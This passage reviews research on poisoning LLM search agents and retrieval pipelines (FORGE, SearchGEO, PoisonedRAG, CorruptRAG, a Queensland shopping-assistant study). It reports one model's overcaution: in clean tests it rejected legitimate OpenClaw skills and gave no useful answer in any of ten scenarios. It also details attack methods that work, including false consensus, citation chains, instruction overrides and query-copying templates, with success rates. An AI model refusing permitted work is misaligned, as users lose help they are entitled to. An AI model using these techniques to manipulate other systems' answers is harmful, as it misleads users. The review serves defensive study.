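Luo and Chen found that two models recommended invented brands more often when they reasoned before answering. They ran each model on all 225 products with reasoning switched on and off. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the invented brand in 56.9% of cases with reasoning and 38.7% without. GLM-4.6V-Flash did so in 80.4% of cases with reasoning and 71.6% without. Qwen's increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because 53 of its answers were wrong only with reasoning and 12 were wrong only without it.

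The size of the effect is less certain. In the main test, where both models also reasoned, their success rates were 45.8% and 73.3%. From those rates, switching reasoning off would have reduced success by only about seven and two percentage points, respectively. The reasoning-off test also covers only two open-weight models, because the others had no equivalent switch.

The six open-weight models nevertheless reasoned at greater length when they mentioned the invented brand without recommending it. Their reasoning had a median length of 7,983 characters in those cases, compared with 1,360 when they recommended the brand and 1,312 when they never mentioned it. Luo and Chen suggest that brief reasoning leads a model to engage with the planted evidence without examining it closely enough to expose the fake. Something else in the pages could also have made the model suspicious, and that suspicion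 could have led it to reason for longer.

Some models made claims that appeared in none of the edited pages. Claude Opus 4.7 described Langyu as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese technology forum), and DeepSeek V4 Pro called it a frequent first choice on review sites and user forums. Answers that recommended an invented brand used phrases suggesting popularity or user approval between 1.5 and 11 times as often as answers that did not.

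### Four defences and their costs

Luo and Chen tried four defences against the three-page attack. They tested the second and fourth only on the open-weight models.

| Defence | Effect on the invented brand | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands without independent support | Average success rose from 43% to 53% | No benefit to set against the harm |
| Keep only brands the model also names without reading any pages | Removed in 95% of cases | 62–79% of real recommendations lost |
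| Keep only brands found in at least four of the ten pages | Removed in 90% of cases | 52–73% of real recommendations lost |
| Put edited publications first and sites with open posting last | Success fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | No recommendations discarded |

The sceptical prompt did the most harm on the six closed models, where the attack's success rate rose by an average of 24 percentage points. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen attribute this to the prompt making the model examine a name it would otherwise have ignored. The wording may also have helped the attacker, because it favoured brands supported by several sources, and the invented brand had more such support than most real ones.

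Part of the increase could come from the scoring. A cautious model might name the invented brand only to explain leaving it out, and the name-matching rule would count that answer as a successful attack. The check for warnings covered the main test but not these runs, so the true harm could be smaller than the published figure.

The third defence depends on knowing how many pages the attacker controls. When Luo and Chen lowered the threshold from four pages to three, the defence caught the invented brand in only 2% of cases, because the brand appeared on exactly three pages. An attacker with a fourth page could presumably pass the four-page threshold.

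Reordering the pages had the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, but the net reduction in fake recommendations was only a sixth. It corrected 219 answers and spoiled 106 others. The new order moved up edited pages that came from news publishers or shops.

### SearchGEO: agents that can search again

The models in FORGE could not search beyond the ten pages they received. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could run several searches before answering. Its benchmark, SearchGEO, has 44 English questions, split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question has an invented product or service for the attacker to promote. The health example is GlucoBalance Pro, a supplement falsely described as clinically proven to manage blood sugar.

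The agent's first search always returned saved Google results that included the planted material. Follow-up searches on closely related subjects also used saved results, while less related searches went to live Google and returned pages without planted material. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified the final answer as recommending the target, even with a caveat such as advice to consult a doctor.

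Chen and colleagues defined five attack modes and tested the first, hidden text, in two versions. One version addressed an instruction to the agent, and the other stated false evidence in the third person. They ran 264 attacks on each of the 13 models.

| Planted material | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text: instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text: false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
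| False claim in the search snippet but not on the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority: one source with invented credentials | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| False consensus: three different sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain: a fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model, with 31.4% of all attacks succeeding. The overall rate was 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, and no attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These totals weight all attacks equally, including those that almost never worked, so they understate the danger from the more effective ones. For example, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target in 72.7% of false-consensus cases.

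The two kinds of hidden text, instructions and false evidence, were put in the same places in the page's code. On Gemini 3 Flash, instructions succeeded on one of 44 questions (2.3%) and false evidence on eight (18.2%). Claims also succeeded more often than instructions in the SIREN experiment.

Subject mattered too. Across all the models, citation chains succeeded in 65.7% of consumer-technology cases and 18.2% of finance cases.

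GPT-5.4-mini wrote the first drafts of the planted pages, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness of the design. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, and the two judges agreed every time. When Opus rewrote some of the planted pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed.

False data can also influence a model by looking like the material an expert would use. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), 12 models had to decide whether to commit to a judgment about 24 events based on price information. They committed in 24.5% of cases without a detailed data panel, 37.6% with a real panel and 36.8% with an entirely fabricated one.

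### How sources seem to agree

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to test whether more planted sources made an attack more persuasive. In the false-consensus attack, success rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Citation chains followed the same pattern, but extra copies of a single forged authority made almost no difference.

A simple calculation shows why agreement between separate sources is persuasive. If the sources are independent, each one multiplies the odds that a claim is true:

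$$\text{odds after reading}=\text{odds before}\times L_1\times L_2\times L_3$$

L is how many times more likely a source is to praise the product if it is good than if it is bad. Suppose a reader gives a product a 10% chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each review has an L of 3. One review raises the chance to 25%, and three independent reviews raise it to 75%. If one seller wrote all three, the second and third reviews add nothing, and even the first is weak evidence because the seller would praise a bad product too.

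The model has to infer from the pages whether their authors are independent. In the false-consensus attack, the sources had different authors, belonged to different types of site and did not cite each other, so nothing obvious connected them. Deleting duplicate pages would not remove them.

Schuster and colleagues found that plain repetition can also work, and that it influenced the models much more than the number of people behind the text. They gave 13 models one table attributed to a government agency and two identical tables, with a conflicting fact, attributed to the same social media user. All 13 had previously favoured the government's version but now favoured the user's. Preferences shifted by about 30 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the 34 points when two different users supplied the identical tables. Listing both users above a single table shifted preferences by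 only six points.

This conflicts with SearchGEO, where adding copies made little difference, but the tasks were very different. Schuster and colleagues made older open-weight models choose between two equally plausible facts about something fictional. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash had to recommend an unknown product when the other search results offered established ones. SearchGEO's comparison is also imperfect, because its copies repeated a forged authority while its distinct sources used other text. Nobody has yet compared copies with reworded versions of the same source across a range of current models.

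Adding fabricated sources also helps an attacker less when the first one is already persuasive. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) measured whether models accepted false claims after reading ten search results. Models accepted them 88.1% of the time with one fabricated document and at least 98.0% of the time with five or more. False agreement adds less when a claim is more plausible to begin with or faces weaker competition.

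Asking several models may not help if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time after a majority vote. Acceptance also remained at least half after review by a judge with access to the original material.

### Attacks that fail but still change the answer

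An answer can move towards the attacker's goal without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0, if it fully agreed with a reference answer, to 1, if it completely adopted the attacker's position. An answer that mentioned the target neutrally scored 0.25, and one that presented it as an option, with hedging, scored 0.5. They then subtracted the same model's score on the clean version of the question.

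A failed attack counted as a silent shift if it raised this score by at least 0.3. Failed citation chains caused silent shifts in 15.0% of cases, forged authority in 9.6% and false consensus in 8.8%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended a target, had silent shifts in eight of its 264 attacked answers.

Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. Hidden text and false snippets almost never succeeded outright, but they produced apparent shifts in 2.5% to 2.7% of failed cases. That range is a rough estimate of the background rate, and the rates for the three stronger attacks are well above it.

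Models were also poor judges of the answers an attack had altered. For the consumer-technology questions, Chen and colleagues asked each model to rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1 and had GPT-5.4-mini rate the same answers. Neither was told whether an attack had taken place. The models gave their own answers an average of 0.80 after failed attacks and 0.61 after successful ones. GPT-5.4-mini's average fell much further, from 0.75 to 0.30.

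### Believing too much and too little

SearchGEO's defence prompt was more detailed than FORGE's. It ranked types of evidence, told the agent to check that domains were authentic and to look for two or three independent sources, and warned that any web page might be hostile. Chen and colleagues tested it on three models. They also tested the default set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, with small changes to make the results comparable.

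| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but many attacks still worked. Citation chains succeeded in 68.2% of cases on Gemini 3 Flash, slightly more than without the prompt. OpenClaw's set-up helped two models, but on Gemini it more than doubled the success rate of forged-authority attacks, from 27.3% to 59.1%. The experiment did not show which part of the set-up was responsible.

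FORGE also gave Gemini 3 Flash a sceptical prompt, and the success rate rose from 13% to 44%. The opposite results could come from the wording, the chance to search again or the way FORGE counts mentions. Developers cannot safely assume that a prompt that helps in one system will help in another.

A low success rate can also hide a different kind of error. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to help choose OpenClaw skills, add-on packages that let the assistant do jobs such as booking travel or handling payroll. Both models scored almost perfectly in the main test.

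In Chen and colleagues' tests with clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of ten scenarios. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw itself, or the idea of using a skill for it, as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. The researchers then planted three sources that agreed on a skill the researchers had invented. Claude rejected the skill in all ten scenarios, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the command to install it. A user who ran that command might install whatever software an attacker had published under that name.

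Across OpenClaw and two similar systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none. Claude's false rejections seem limited to a narrower set of conditions. It made none in four scenarios where the skill would only read information, though it still gave no useful answer in three-quarters of those cases. It also made none in three clean tests with Hermes Agent, one of the other systems.

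The two models may have resisted the main attacks for different reasons. Claude often pointed out that the planted sources looked coordinated. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied more on knowledge from training. That knowledge helps with questions about password managers, because the model can recommend one that appeared in its training data, but it helps much less with questions about add-ons for a recent tool.

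### Why the two benchmarks disagree

FORGE and SearchGEO rank the same models in nearly opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the target in SearchGEO but recommended the invented brand in about half of FORGE's cases. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in FORGE and the least resistant in SearchGEO.

| | FORGE | SearchGEO |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Real pages with the brand changed | New pages on invented sites |
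| Language | Mainly Chinese | English |
| Task | Five recommendations for goods or services | Advice on health, finance, law or technology |
| Further searching | No | Yes |
| Measure of success | Invented name appears in the answer | Judge model finds a recommendation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |

Both studies list the same identifiers for these two models, so different model versions do not explain the gap. The number of planted pages does not explain it either. SearchGEO's false-consensus attack used three pages at the top of the results, as FORGE did, and its rates were 0.0% for Sonnet and 72.7% for Gemini. The gap between the benchmarks is therefore larger than in the overall figures.

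The success criterion is not the main cause either. Almost all of FORGE's successes in the main test were actual recommendations, and SearchGEO's judge counted even hedged recommendations as successes.

Experiments in FORGE show that the planted text makes a large difference. Luo and Chen repeated the test on 75 products with two other kinds of text, a promotional paragraph inserted into an otherwise unchanged page and a new article that replaced the original. In a separate test, they swapped brands in English pages about smartphones, skincare and San Francisco restaurants.

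| Version of the FORGE test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Brand swapped, 75 products | 47% | 19% |
| Paragraph inserted, same products | 7% | 9% |
| New article, same products | 24% | 56% |
| Brand swapped, matching Chinese categories | 67% | 22% |
| Brand swapped, English | 47% | 60% |

With completely new articles, Gemini became more vulnerable than Sonnet, as it was in SearchGEO. The products and page ranks were the same, so the change in text must have caused the reversal. Sonnet may be good at detecting promotional text, which would leave it less to detect in a genuine review containing one false name. The experiment shows only that the type of text matters, not which features Sonnet detects.

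The English test also reversed the order, but it used new products and American search results, with only 30 cases per model. Language, market and choice of product could each have contributed. SearchGEO used both English and newly written pages. Within FORGE, each of these changes had moved the two models toward SearchGEO's results, but neither alone brought Sonnet close to zero, and Luo and Chen did not test them together.

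The remaining differences are plausible causes, but they haven't been tested directly. SearchGEO's questions may make a model more cautious because bad medical or legal advice can do serious harm. However, Sonnet recommended invented brands for two-thirds of the dietary supplements in FORGE, so a health-related subject was not enough to protect it. FORGE's request for five recommendations may encourage a model to fill the last places with doubtful brands, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet put the invented brand first in 30% of all its answers.

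Further searching could have helped Sonnet find contrary evidence. It averaged 2.31 searches per question, but only 0.12 of those went to live Google, so most of its extra searches used the saved results. Gemini 3 Flash searched slightly more often and did worst. The number of searches alone therefore explains little, though a model that is already suspicious may make better use of them. SearchGEO also put its planted pages on invented sites, whereas FORGE kept real addresses. Neither benchmark tested the effect of the address separately.

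The disagreement about rank is easier to resolve, at least partly, because FORGE and SearchGEO moved different numbers of sources. FORGE moved one edited page through the results and found that it had little effect below first place. SearchGEO moved three agreeing sources together and found no significant difference between the top, middle and bottom of the list. A group of agreeing sources may still affect the answer at ranks where a single page has little effect.

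The two tests also covered different models, six open-weight ones in FORGE and only Gemini 3 Flash in SearchGEO. A test with 44 questions could easily miss moderate differences, and the false-consensus rates did vary, at 77% at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. The results do not show that rank is unimportant in general.

### Newer tests

Developers have released newer models since these two studies, so the individual scores may no longer describe the models people use. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents in a larger environment of about 72,000 real web pages. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, promotes an invented brand with the same false claim at three levels of sophistication. The first level states the claim directly, often in a personal or community post. The second places it in an ordinary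 guide, ranking or review, and the third adds ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback that seem to confirm it. Each level uses the same number of planted pages.

Agents became worse at recognising false evidence as the apparent confirmation increased. This test of false support is cleaner than FORGE's because the claim and the number of pages stayed fixed. The result also supports SearchGEO's finding that an attack becomes stronger when separate pieces of evidence seem to agree.

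HAE-GEO also varied whether models could search for themselves, which FORGE and SearchGEO did not. Agents that could search and open pages recommended the invented brand less often than models that received all the material at once, but they were not consistently better at recognising the false evidence or giving useful answers. This makes further searching a more credible explanation for some of SearchGEO's lower rates, though it does not explain the contrast between Sonnet and Gemini.

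A prompt that urged caution made the agents check more claims against independent pages, but checking rarely led an agent to drop the invented brand if the agent already considered the brand a candidate. This may be another reason sceptical prompts have had mixed results.

An attacker may not need false evidence if mentioning a brand is enough. Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, had language models rewrite one sentence in an informational article so that it named an invented brand. The sentence could not recommend the brand, claim it was better than others or describe functions it did not have. The tests used 1,000 articles, five response models and questions that never named the brand.

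In the most favourable condition, the brand appeared in 62.7% of answers, and in 75.9% of those where the search returned the altered passage. The questions in that condition came from the original version of the same article, which made the passage easy to find. The test counted any mention of the brand, so these rates are not comparable with the recommendation rates in FORGE or SearchGEO. They do show that filters looking for exaggerated praise or fake reviews would miss some of the text that gets an unknown brand mentioned in answers.

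## Attacks tested through the whole pipeline

An attacker needs the same text to get a page retrieved and to change the generator's answer, and success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the other. Most of the experiments described so far measured only one step, but several groups have now measured how often the same text succeeds at both.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tried to make a question-answering system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. With M target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a target answer Rᵢ for each, the attacker looks for the set of planted texts Γ that solves

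$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\Big(\text{LLM}\big(Q_i,\;\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big)$$

Here D is the original corpus, and 𝓔 is the few texts that the retriever returns when it searches D and the planted texts together. The indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the system gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The planted texts enter the formula only through 𝓔, so a planted text that the retriever doesn't return contributes nothing.

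The attacker in this study cannot see the corpus or query the generator, so Zou and colleagues used two simpler conditions that each planted text should meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top results for the question. The generation condition is that a model reading only this text would give the target answer. The generation condition is a simplification because the real generator also reads other texts, which may contradict the planted one.

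The two conditions can conflict, because an exact copy of the question is highly similar to it but contains no answer, while a fluent false statement may not resemble the question closely enough to rank well. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two sub-texts, P = S ⊕ I, using S to get the text retrieved and I to produce the wrong answer. For I, GPT-4 writes about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, and the attacker checks that a model given this text outputs that answer. This took 1.62 attempts on average on Natural Questions. For S, an attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question itself. An attacker with the retriever's weights can improve S with HotFlip, the word-swapping method described earlier.

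Zou and colleagues compared the combined text with texts that met only one condition. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the retriever returned five passages per question.

| Planted text | Share of the five places filled | Target answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| String computed for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
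| String computed for a generator | 0% | 2% |
| False statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Instruction that includes the question | 73% | 62% |
| Question joined to false statement | 96% | 97% |

In the first two rows, retrieval was nearly perfect but had almost no effect on the answer. In the third, the text never reached the generator. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, the false statement alone filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time, so how much S adds depends on the collection.

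The 97% result is for PaLM 2, which Google has since retired, but GPT-4 gave the same figure. The test conditions also strongly favoured the attacker. The planted texts filled 4.8 of the five places on average, so the generator rarely received anything that contradicted them. The attacker could write to the corpus and knew the exact wording of each question, and the pipeline had no reranker between the retriever and the generator.

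### Newer models and more competition

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran PoisonedRAG's original code with GPT-4o-mini in place of PaLM 2. Success on Natural Questions fell to 62%, although planted texts still made up 96% of the retrieved texts, so the loss came from the generation stage. GPT-4o-mini had also written the planted texts, so the drop does not by itself show that the newer model was more resistant to the attack. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, success against the same GPT-4o-mini generator rose to 84%.

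The benchmark also changed how much competition the planted texts faced, by adding correct texts to the corpus for each target question.

| Correct texts added per question | Share of places filled by planted texts | Target answer given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 62% |
| 5 | 48% | 11% |
| 30 | 19% | 3% |

With five correct texts added, the planted texts still took almost half of the retrieved places but changed only 11% of the answers. The correct texts therefore both displaced some planted texts and gave the generator evidence against those that remained. The size of the effect is probably exaggerated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts and the researchers put the target question at the start of each one, as the attacker does. Few real collections contain five correct passages that open with the user's exact question.

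Small changes to retrieval could also determine whether an attack worked. On Natural Questions, Phantom, which plants text to make a system refuse to answer, succeeded 97% of the time when the retriever used the dot product but never when it used cosine similarity. Attacks were also less effective in conversations, where the system rewrote each question using earlier turns and so no longer searched for the wording the attacker had copied.

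### One planted text instead of five

An overlapping team removed PoisonedRAG's advantage in numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed the attacker only one text per question, so that genuine passages would usually fill the other four places. Under this limit PoisonedRAG succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. (The benchmark's 62% comes from different questions and settings, so the two figures don't show that one text works better than five.)

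CorruptRAG, the paper's own attack, succeeded 97% of the time with text built from a fixed template and 95% of the time when a language model had rewritten the text as ordinary prose. The retriever returned the planted text in 98% or 99% of cases for all three attacks, so the improvement came from the text's effect on the generator. PoisonedRAG's text gives only the wrong answer, while CorruptRAG's also mentions the correct answer and describes it as out of date, to counter the competing passages. The attacker has to know the correct answer first, but can usually get it by asking the system.

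The copied question also affected generation. When the researchers moved it from the start of the template text to the end, the retriever still returned the text 98% of the time, but the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 78%. The roles of the two sub-texts are therefore less separate than PoisonedRAG's design suggests.

CorruptRAG's resistance to competition from correct texts is less certain. In its developers' test with extra correct material, the template version still succeeded 80% of the time, while PoisonedRAG dropped to 14%. In the benchmark, adding five correct texts cut the template version's success rate from 89% to 14%. The benchmark's correct texts also began with the question, and they pushed the planted texts out of nearly all the retrieved places. A planted text can't override other sources unless it is retrieved. The prose version kept more of those places and still succeeded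 half the time.

Another way around the conflict is to search for a single string that works at both stages. Joint-GCG (2025) does this by combining gradients from the retriever and the generator when choosing each replacement token. The two models generally tokenize text differently, so the method must first translate between their vocabularies. It requires access to the weights of both models, whereas the simpler version of PoisonedRAG requires access to neither.

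### A system with ordinary settings

*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) tested a system built with the default settings of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such systems. The collection held a genuine document with the right answer to each of 119 questions, along with 3,000 unrelated documents. The attacker added a false document for the target question. The system cut every document into chunks of up to 1,000 characters and gave the six top-ranked chunks to Llama 3 8B. The researchers also asked reworded versions of the questions, so the attacker no longer knew the exact query.

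Only two of the individual methods compared in the paper came close to the success rate of around 40% that its summary gives for most attacks. Copying the expected question into the document produced the attacker's answer 38.7% of the time, and having a language model write a sentence linking the question to the document did so 37.0% of the time. The other methods, which compute a string to raise the document's rank, succeeded between 18.5% and 24.4% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a false document with no optimisation. Counting answers that gave both the right and the wrong information would raise the best result to 58%.

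Those figures are for text placed directly before the false answer. When the copied question was at the start of the document, the success rate fell to 23.5%. The toolkit may then put the question and the false answer in separate chunks, and the retriever can find the first without the second. De Stefano and colleagues also found that two plain false documents worked about as well as one optimised document, which is much easier for someone who can publish freely.

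Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied the settings systematically, running 432 combinations. Their planted texts opened with a sentence containing both the question and the false claim. The main effects on average were:

- Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of finding a planted one by about nine percentage points.
- Replacing the keyword retriever with an embedding retriever lowered attack success by about seven points, and a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by about 14.
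- Replacing Llama 4 Scout with gpt-oss-120b as the generator raised attack success by about 17 points, apparently because gpt-oss-120b declined to answer less often.

The retriever's effect differed greatly between the two question sets, a difference the averages don't show. This was the strongest interaction the researchers found. None of the 432 combinations included a reranker.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

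In May 2026, Yin and colleagues at the University of Queensland published a test that did include one. It covered recommendations instead of factual questions, using product listings and real search queries from Amazon. They kept queries with at least 40 products that people had graded for relevance, then sampled 200 for a keyword retriever (BM25) and 200 for an embedding retriever (BGE-large). The pipeline, described earlier, narrowed ten products to five and then to three recommendations. One small model, Qwen3-8B, reranked the products and wrote the answers.

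The researchers tested seven attacks, all introduced by others. The instruction override of Qian and colleagues adds a fixed command to the end of a listing. Three attacks use a language model to write and revise the text: the two versions of CORE, which produce reasoned comparisons and customer reviews, and TAP, the search method of Pfrommer and colleagues. The last three, STS, RAF and SRP, compute strings from gradients. The researchers computed these on Qwen3-8B itself, to give the gradient attacks the best possible chance.

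Each attack rewrote the listing of a product that originally ranked sixth or tenth. Both positions fall just outside the generator's input, so the product would never have been recommended without the attack. In the end-to-end test, the researchers put the altered listing back into the corpus, indexed it again and reran the whole pipeline. In the frozen test, they kept the old list of ten products and swapped in the altered listing at its old position. The reranker still ran, unlike in many earlier frozen-context tests. They also fed the ten products directly to the generator, which is closer to how most attack papers measure success.

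The table shows how often the generator recommended a target that had started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers.

| Attack | Generator alone | Retrieval frozen, reranker running | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.7% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.7% | 40.2% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.7% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| STS | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
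| RAF | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the danger. The results for TAP support this, since its success fell with each added stage. The results for the instruction override support it in only one of two comparisons. Its success fell from 43.5% in the frozen test to 14.7% end to end, but it was only 11.0% with the generator alone. Both versions of CORE also did better in the full pipeline than with the generator alone. For targets that started in sixth place, they also beat their frozen results: CORE-review rose from 58% to 66%, and CORE-reason from 56% to 69.5%. A frozen test can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success, because it leaves out both the chance that the retriever will drop the page and the chance that an earlier stage will promote it.

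The pipeline also explains little of the gradient attacks' failure, because they hardly worked even when the generator read them directly, though Yin and colleagues describe them as collapsing before they reach it. Even with the target in a better position, sixth in the list, none got it recommended more than 13.5% of the time. They were also slow, each taking between 18 and 40 minutes per query on a high-end graphics processor, compared with little more than a minute for CORE or TAP.

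### Which step stops each attack

The published end-to-end rates are cumulative, so dividing each by the one before it gives the three factors introduced at the start of the report. For the instruction override with keyword retrieval, the retriever returned 50.5% of the altered listings, 15.5% reached the generator and 12% ended up in the answer. The factors are therefore 0.505, then 0.155/0.505 = 0.307, then 0.12/0.155 = 0.774, and

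$$0.505\times0.307\times0.774=0.12$$

For CORE-reason with embedding retrieval, the same calculation gives

$$0.985\times0.736\times0.814=0.59$$

| Attack and retriever | Retrieved | Reaches generator, if retrieved | Recommended, if read | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override, keyword | 0.505 | 0.307 | 0.774 | 0.12 |
| Instruction override, embedding | 0.680 | 0.375 | 0.686 | 0.175 |
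| TAP, keyword | 0.895 | 0.453 | 0.975 | 0.395 |
| TAP, embedding | 0.870 | 0.523 | 0.901 | 0.41 |
| CORE-review, keyword | 0.895 | 0.682 | 0.762 | 0.465 |
| CORE-review, embedding | 0.950 | 0.647 | 0.764 | 0.47 |
| CORE-reason, keyword | 0.910 | 0.687 | 0.768 | 0.48 |
| CORE-reason, embedding | 0.985 | 0.736 | 0.814 | 0.59 |
| STS, keyword | 0.665 | 0.015 | 0.500 | 0.005 |
| SRP, embedding | 0.795 | 0.082 | 0.154 | 0.01 |

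The instruction override often fails at two steps, retrieval and reranking. Its command is unrelated to the shopper's query, which weakens the listing's match, so the retriever drops about half of the listings in the keyword test. The reranker then removes most of the rest. Perfect retrieval would have raised overall success only from 12% to about 24%, if the other factors stayed the same.

The gradient attacks fail almost entirely at reranking. With keyword retrieval, 133 of the 200 STS listings reached the reranker and only two reached the generator, which recommended one of them. Two listings are too few for the factor of 0.5 in the last step to be a useful measure of how persuasive STS is. TAP also loses more listings at reranking than at any other step, but the generator recommended nearly every TAP product that it received. CORE performs best overall because none of its steps is as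 weak as these.

The last factor is less impressive than it looks, because the generator had to choose three products from five, which gives a random product a 60% chance. CORE's 76% to 81% is only moderately above that, and much of its success came from getting into the top five. TAP's 90% to 98% is better evidence of influence over the generator. In the generator-alone test, the generator chose three products from ten, so a random product had a 30% chance. CORE's targets did no better than that, but they were listed last, where an ordinary product would probably have done worse.

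CORE-reason has a high retrieval factor because its listings repeat the shopper's query. On the 55 queries common to both samples, embedding retrieval ranked these listings about 2.2 places higher than keyword retrieval did and got them into the generator's input about 20 percentage points more often. Pereira and colleagues, by contrast, found keyword retrieval more exposed to planted text. For the other attacks in the Queensland study, the choice of retriever made little consistent difference. No retriever is therefore safer in general, and an operator would have to test its retriever on its own documents.

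### Promotion, truncation and position

The reranker helps attackers by reordering the products but hinders them by shortening the list. Yin and colleagues measured these effects separately. When the reranker reordered the ten products and passed all of them on, attack success rose by an average of 16.5 percentage points over feeding the generator the original list. The gain was 25.5 points for the instruction override, TAP and CORE, whose targets rose to about third place, and 4.5 points for the gradient attacks. Cutting the reordered list to five then lowered success by 4.6 points on average. TAP lost 17 points because the reranker often left its targets between sixth and tenth. The instruction override lost only half a point because, in this test, its targets nearly always either reached the top five or failed anyway.

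The position of the altered listing also mattered. It did better toward one end of the list at one stage and toward the opposite end at the other. The researchers moved the same listing between sixth and tenth place and left the other eight products where they were. For targets that originally ranked tenth, the results were as follows.

| Attack | Reranker puts it in top three: from 6th place | From 10th place | Generator recommends it: from 6th place | From 10th place |
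|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 31.2% | 66.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| TAP | 40.0% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| CORE-review | 43.5% | 61.5% | 40.2% | 30.2% |
| CORE-reason | 42.8% | 58.8% | 39.2% | 30.5% |

The same model did both jobs, so the difference must come from the task or the way the prompt presents the products. The reranker received the products one at a time, as turns in a conversation, with the request to rank them right after the last one. The generator received them as a single list. This difference in format could explain why later products did better with the reranker, but the study doesn't test the cause.

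The two preferences can work together in an attacker's favour. When the retriever puts a listing last, the reranker is more likely to move it to the front, where the generator tends to favour it. The frozen test always gave the target this advantage by keeping it in tenth place, but in the end-to-end test the target could appear at any position. This may be why the reranker put the instruction override in the top five in 65% of frozen cases with keyword retrieval, but in only 31% of the end-to-end cases where the retriever returned it.

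### How far the Queensland results apply

The percentages come from one model with eight billion parameters, which the researchers chose partly because earlier work had shown it was vulnerable to instruction overrides. A larger or newer model might reject more of the planted text, or follow it more closely. The same model also wrote the CORE texts, and a stronger model might have written better ones, as one did for PoisonedRAG.

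All the products came from one shopping corpus, and each listing had only a title and bullet points. Amazon's assistant could also consider ratings, sales history and the seller's reputation, which a seller can't change by editing a description. Leaving these out probably makes the attacks look stronger than they would be on a real marketplace. The study also gives no estimate for products that start far outside the top ten, for which the first step would be much harder.

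In other ways the test may understate the threat, because none of the attackers revised their text against the whole pipeline. The instruction override targets the reranker but doesn't help retrieval, and the gradient attacks target only the generator. An attacker able to query the complete system could revise the text after a failure at any stage.

### A detector for the planted text

Yin and colleagues also tried to catch the altered listings before they reached the generator, using three off-the-shelf detectors from Meta and Alibaba. The detectors did badly on the attacks that mattered most. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, recognised the instruction override and most STS strings but missed almost every CORE and TAP listing. This makes sense for CORE, because a fake review contains nothing that looks like a command.

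The researchers then trained Prompt Guard 2 further on examples of all seven attacks, taken from 104 queries, and tested it on other queries. With equal numbers of attacked and clean listings, its F1 score averaged 96.9%. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. About 3% of the alarms were false.

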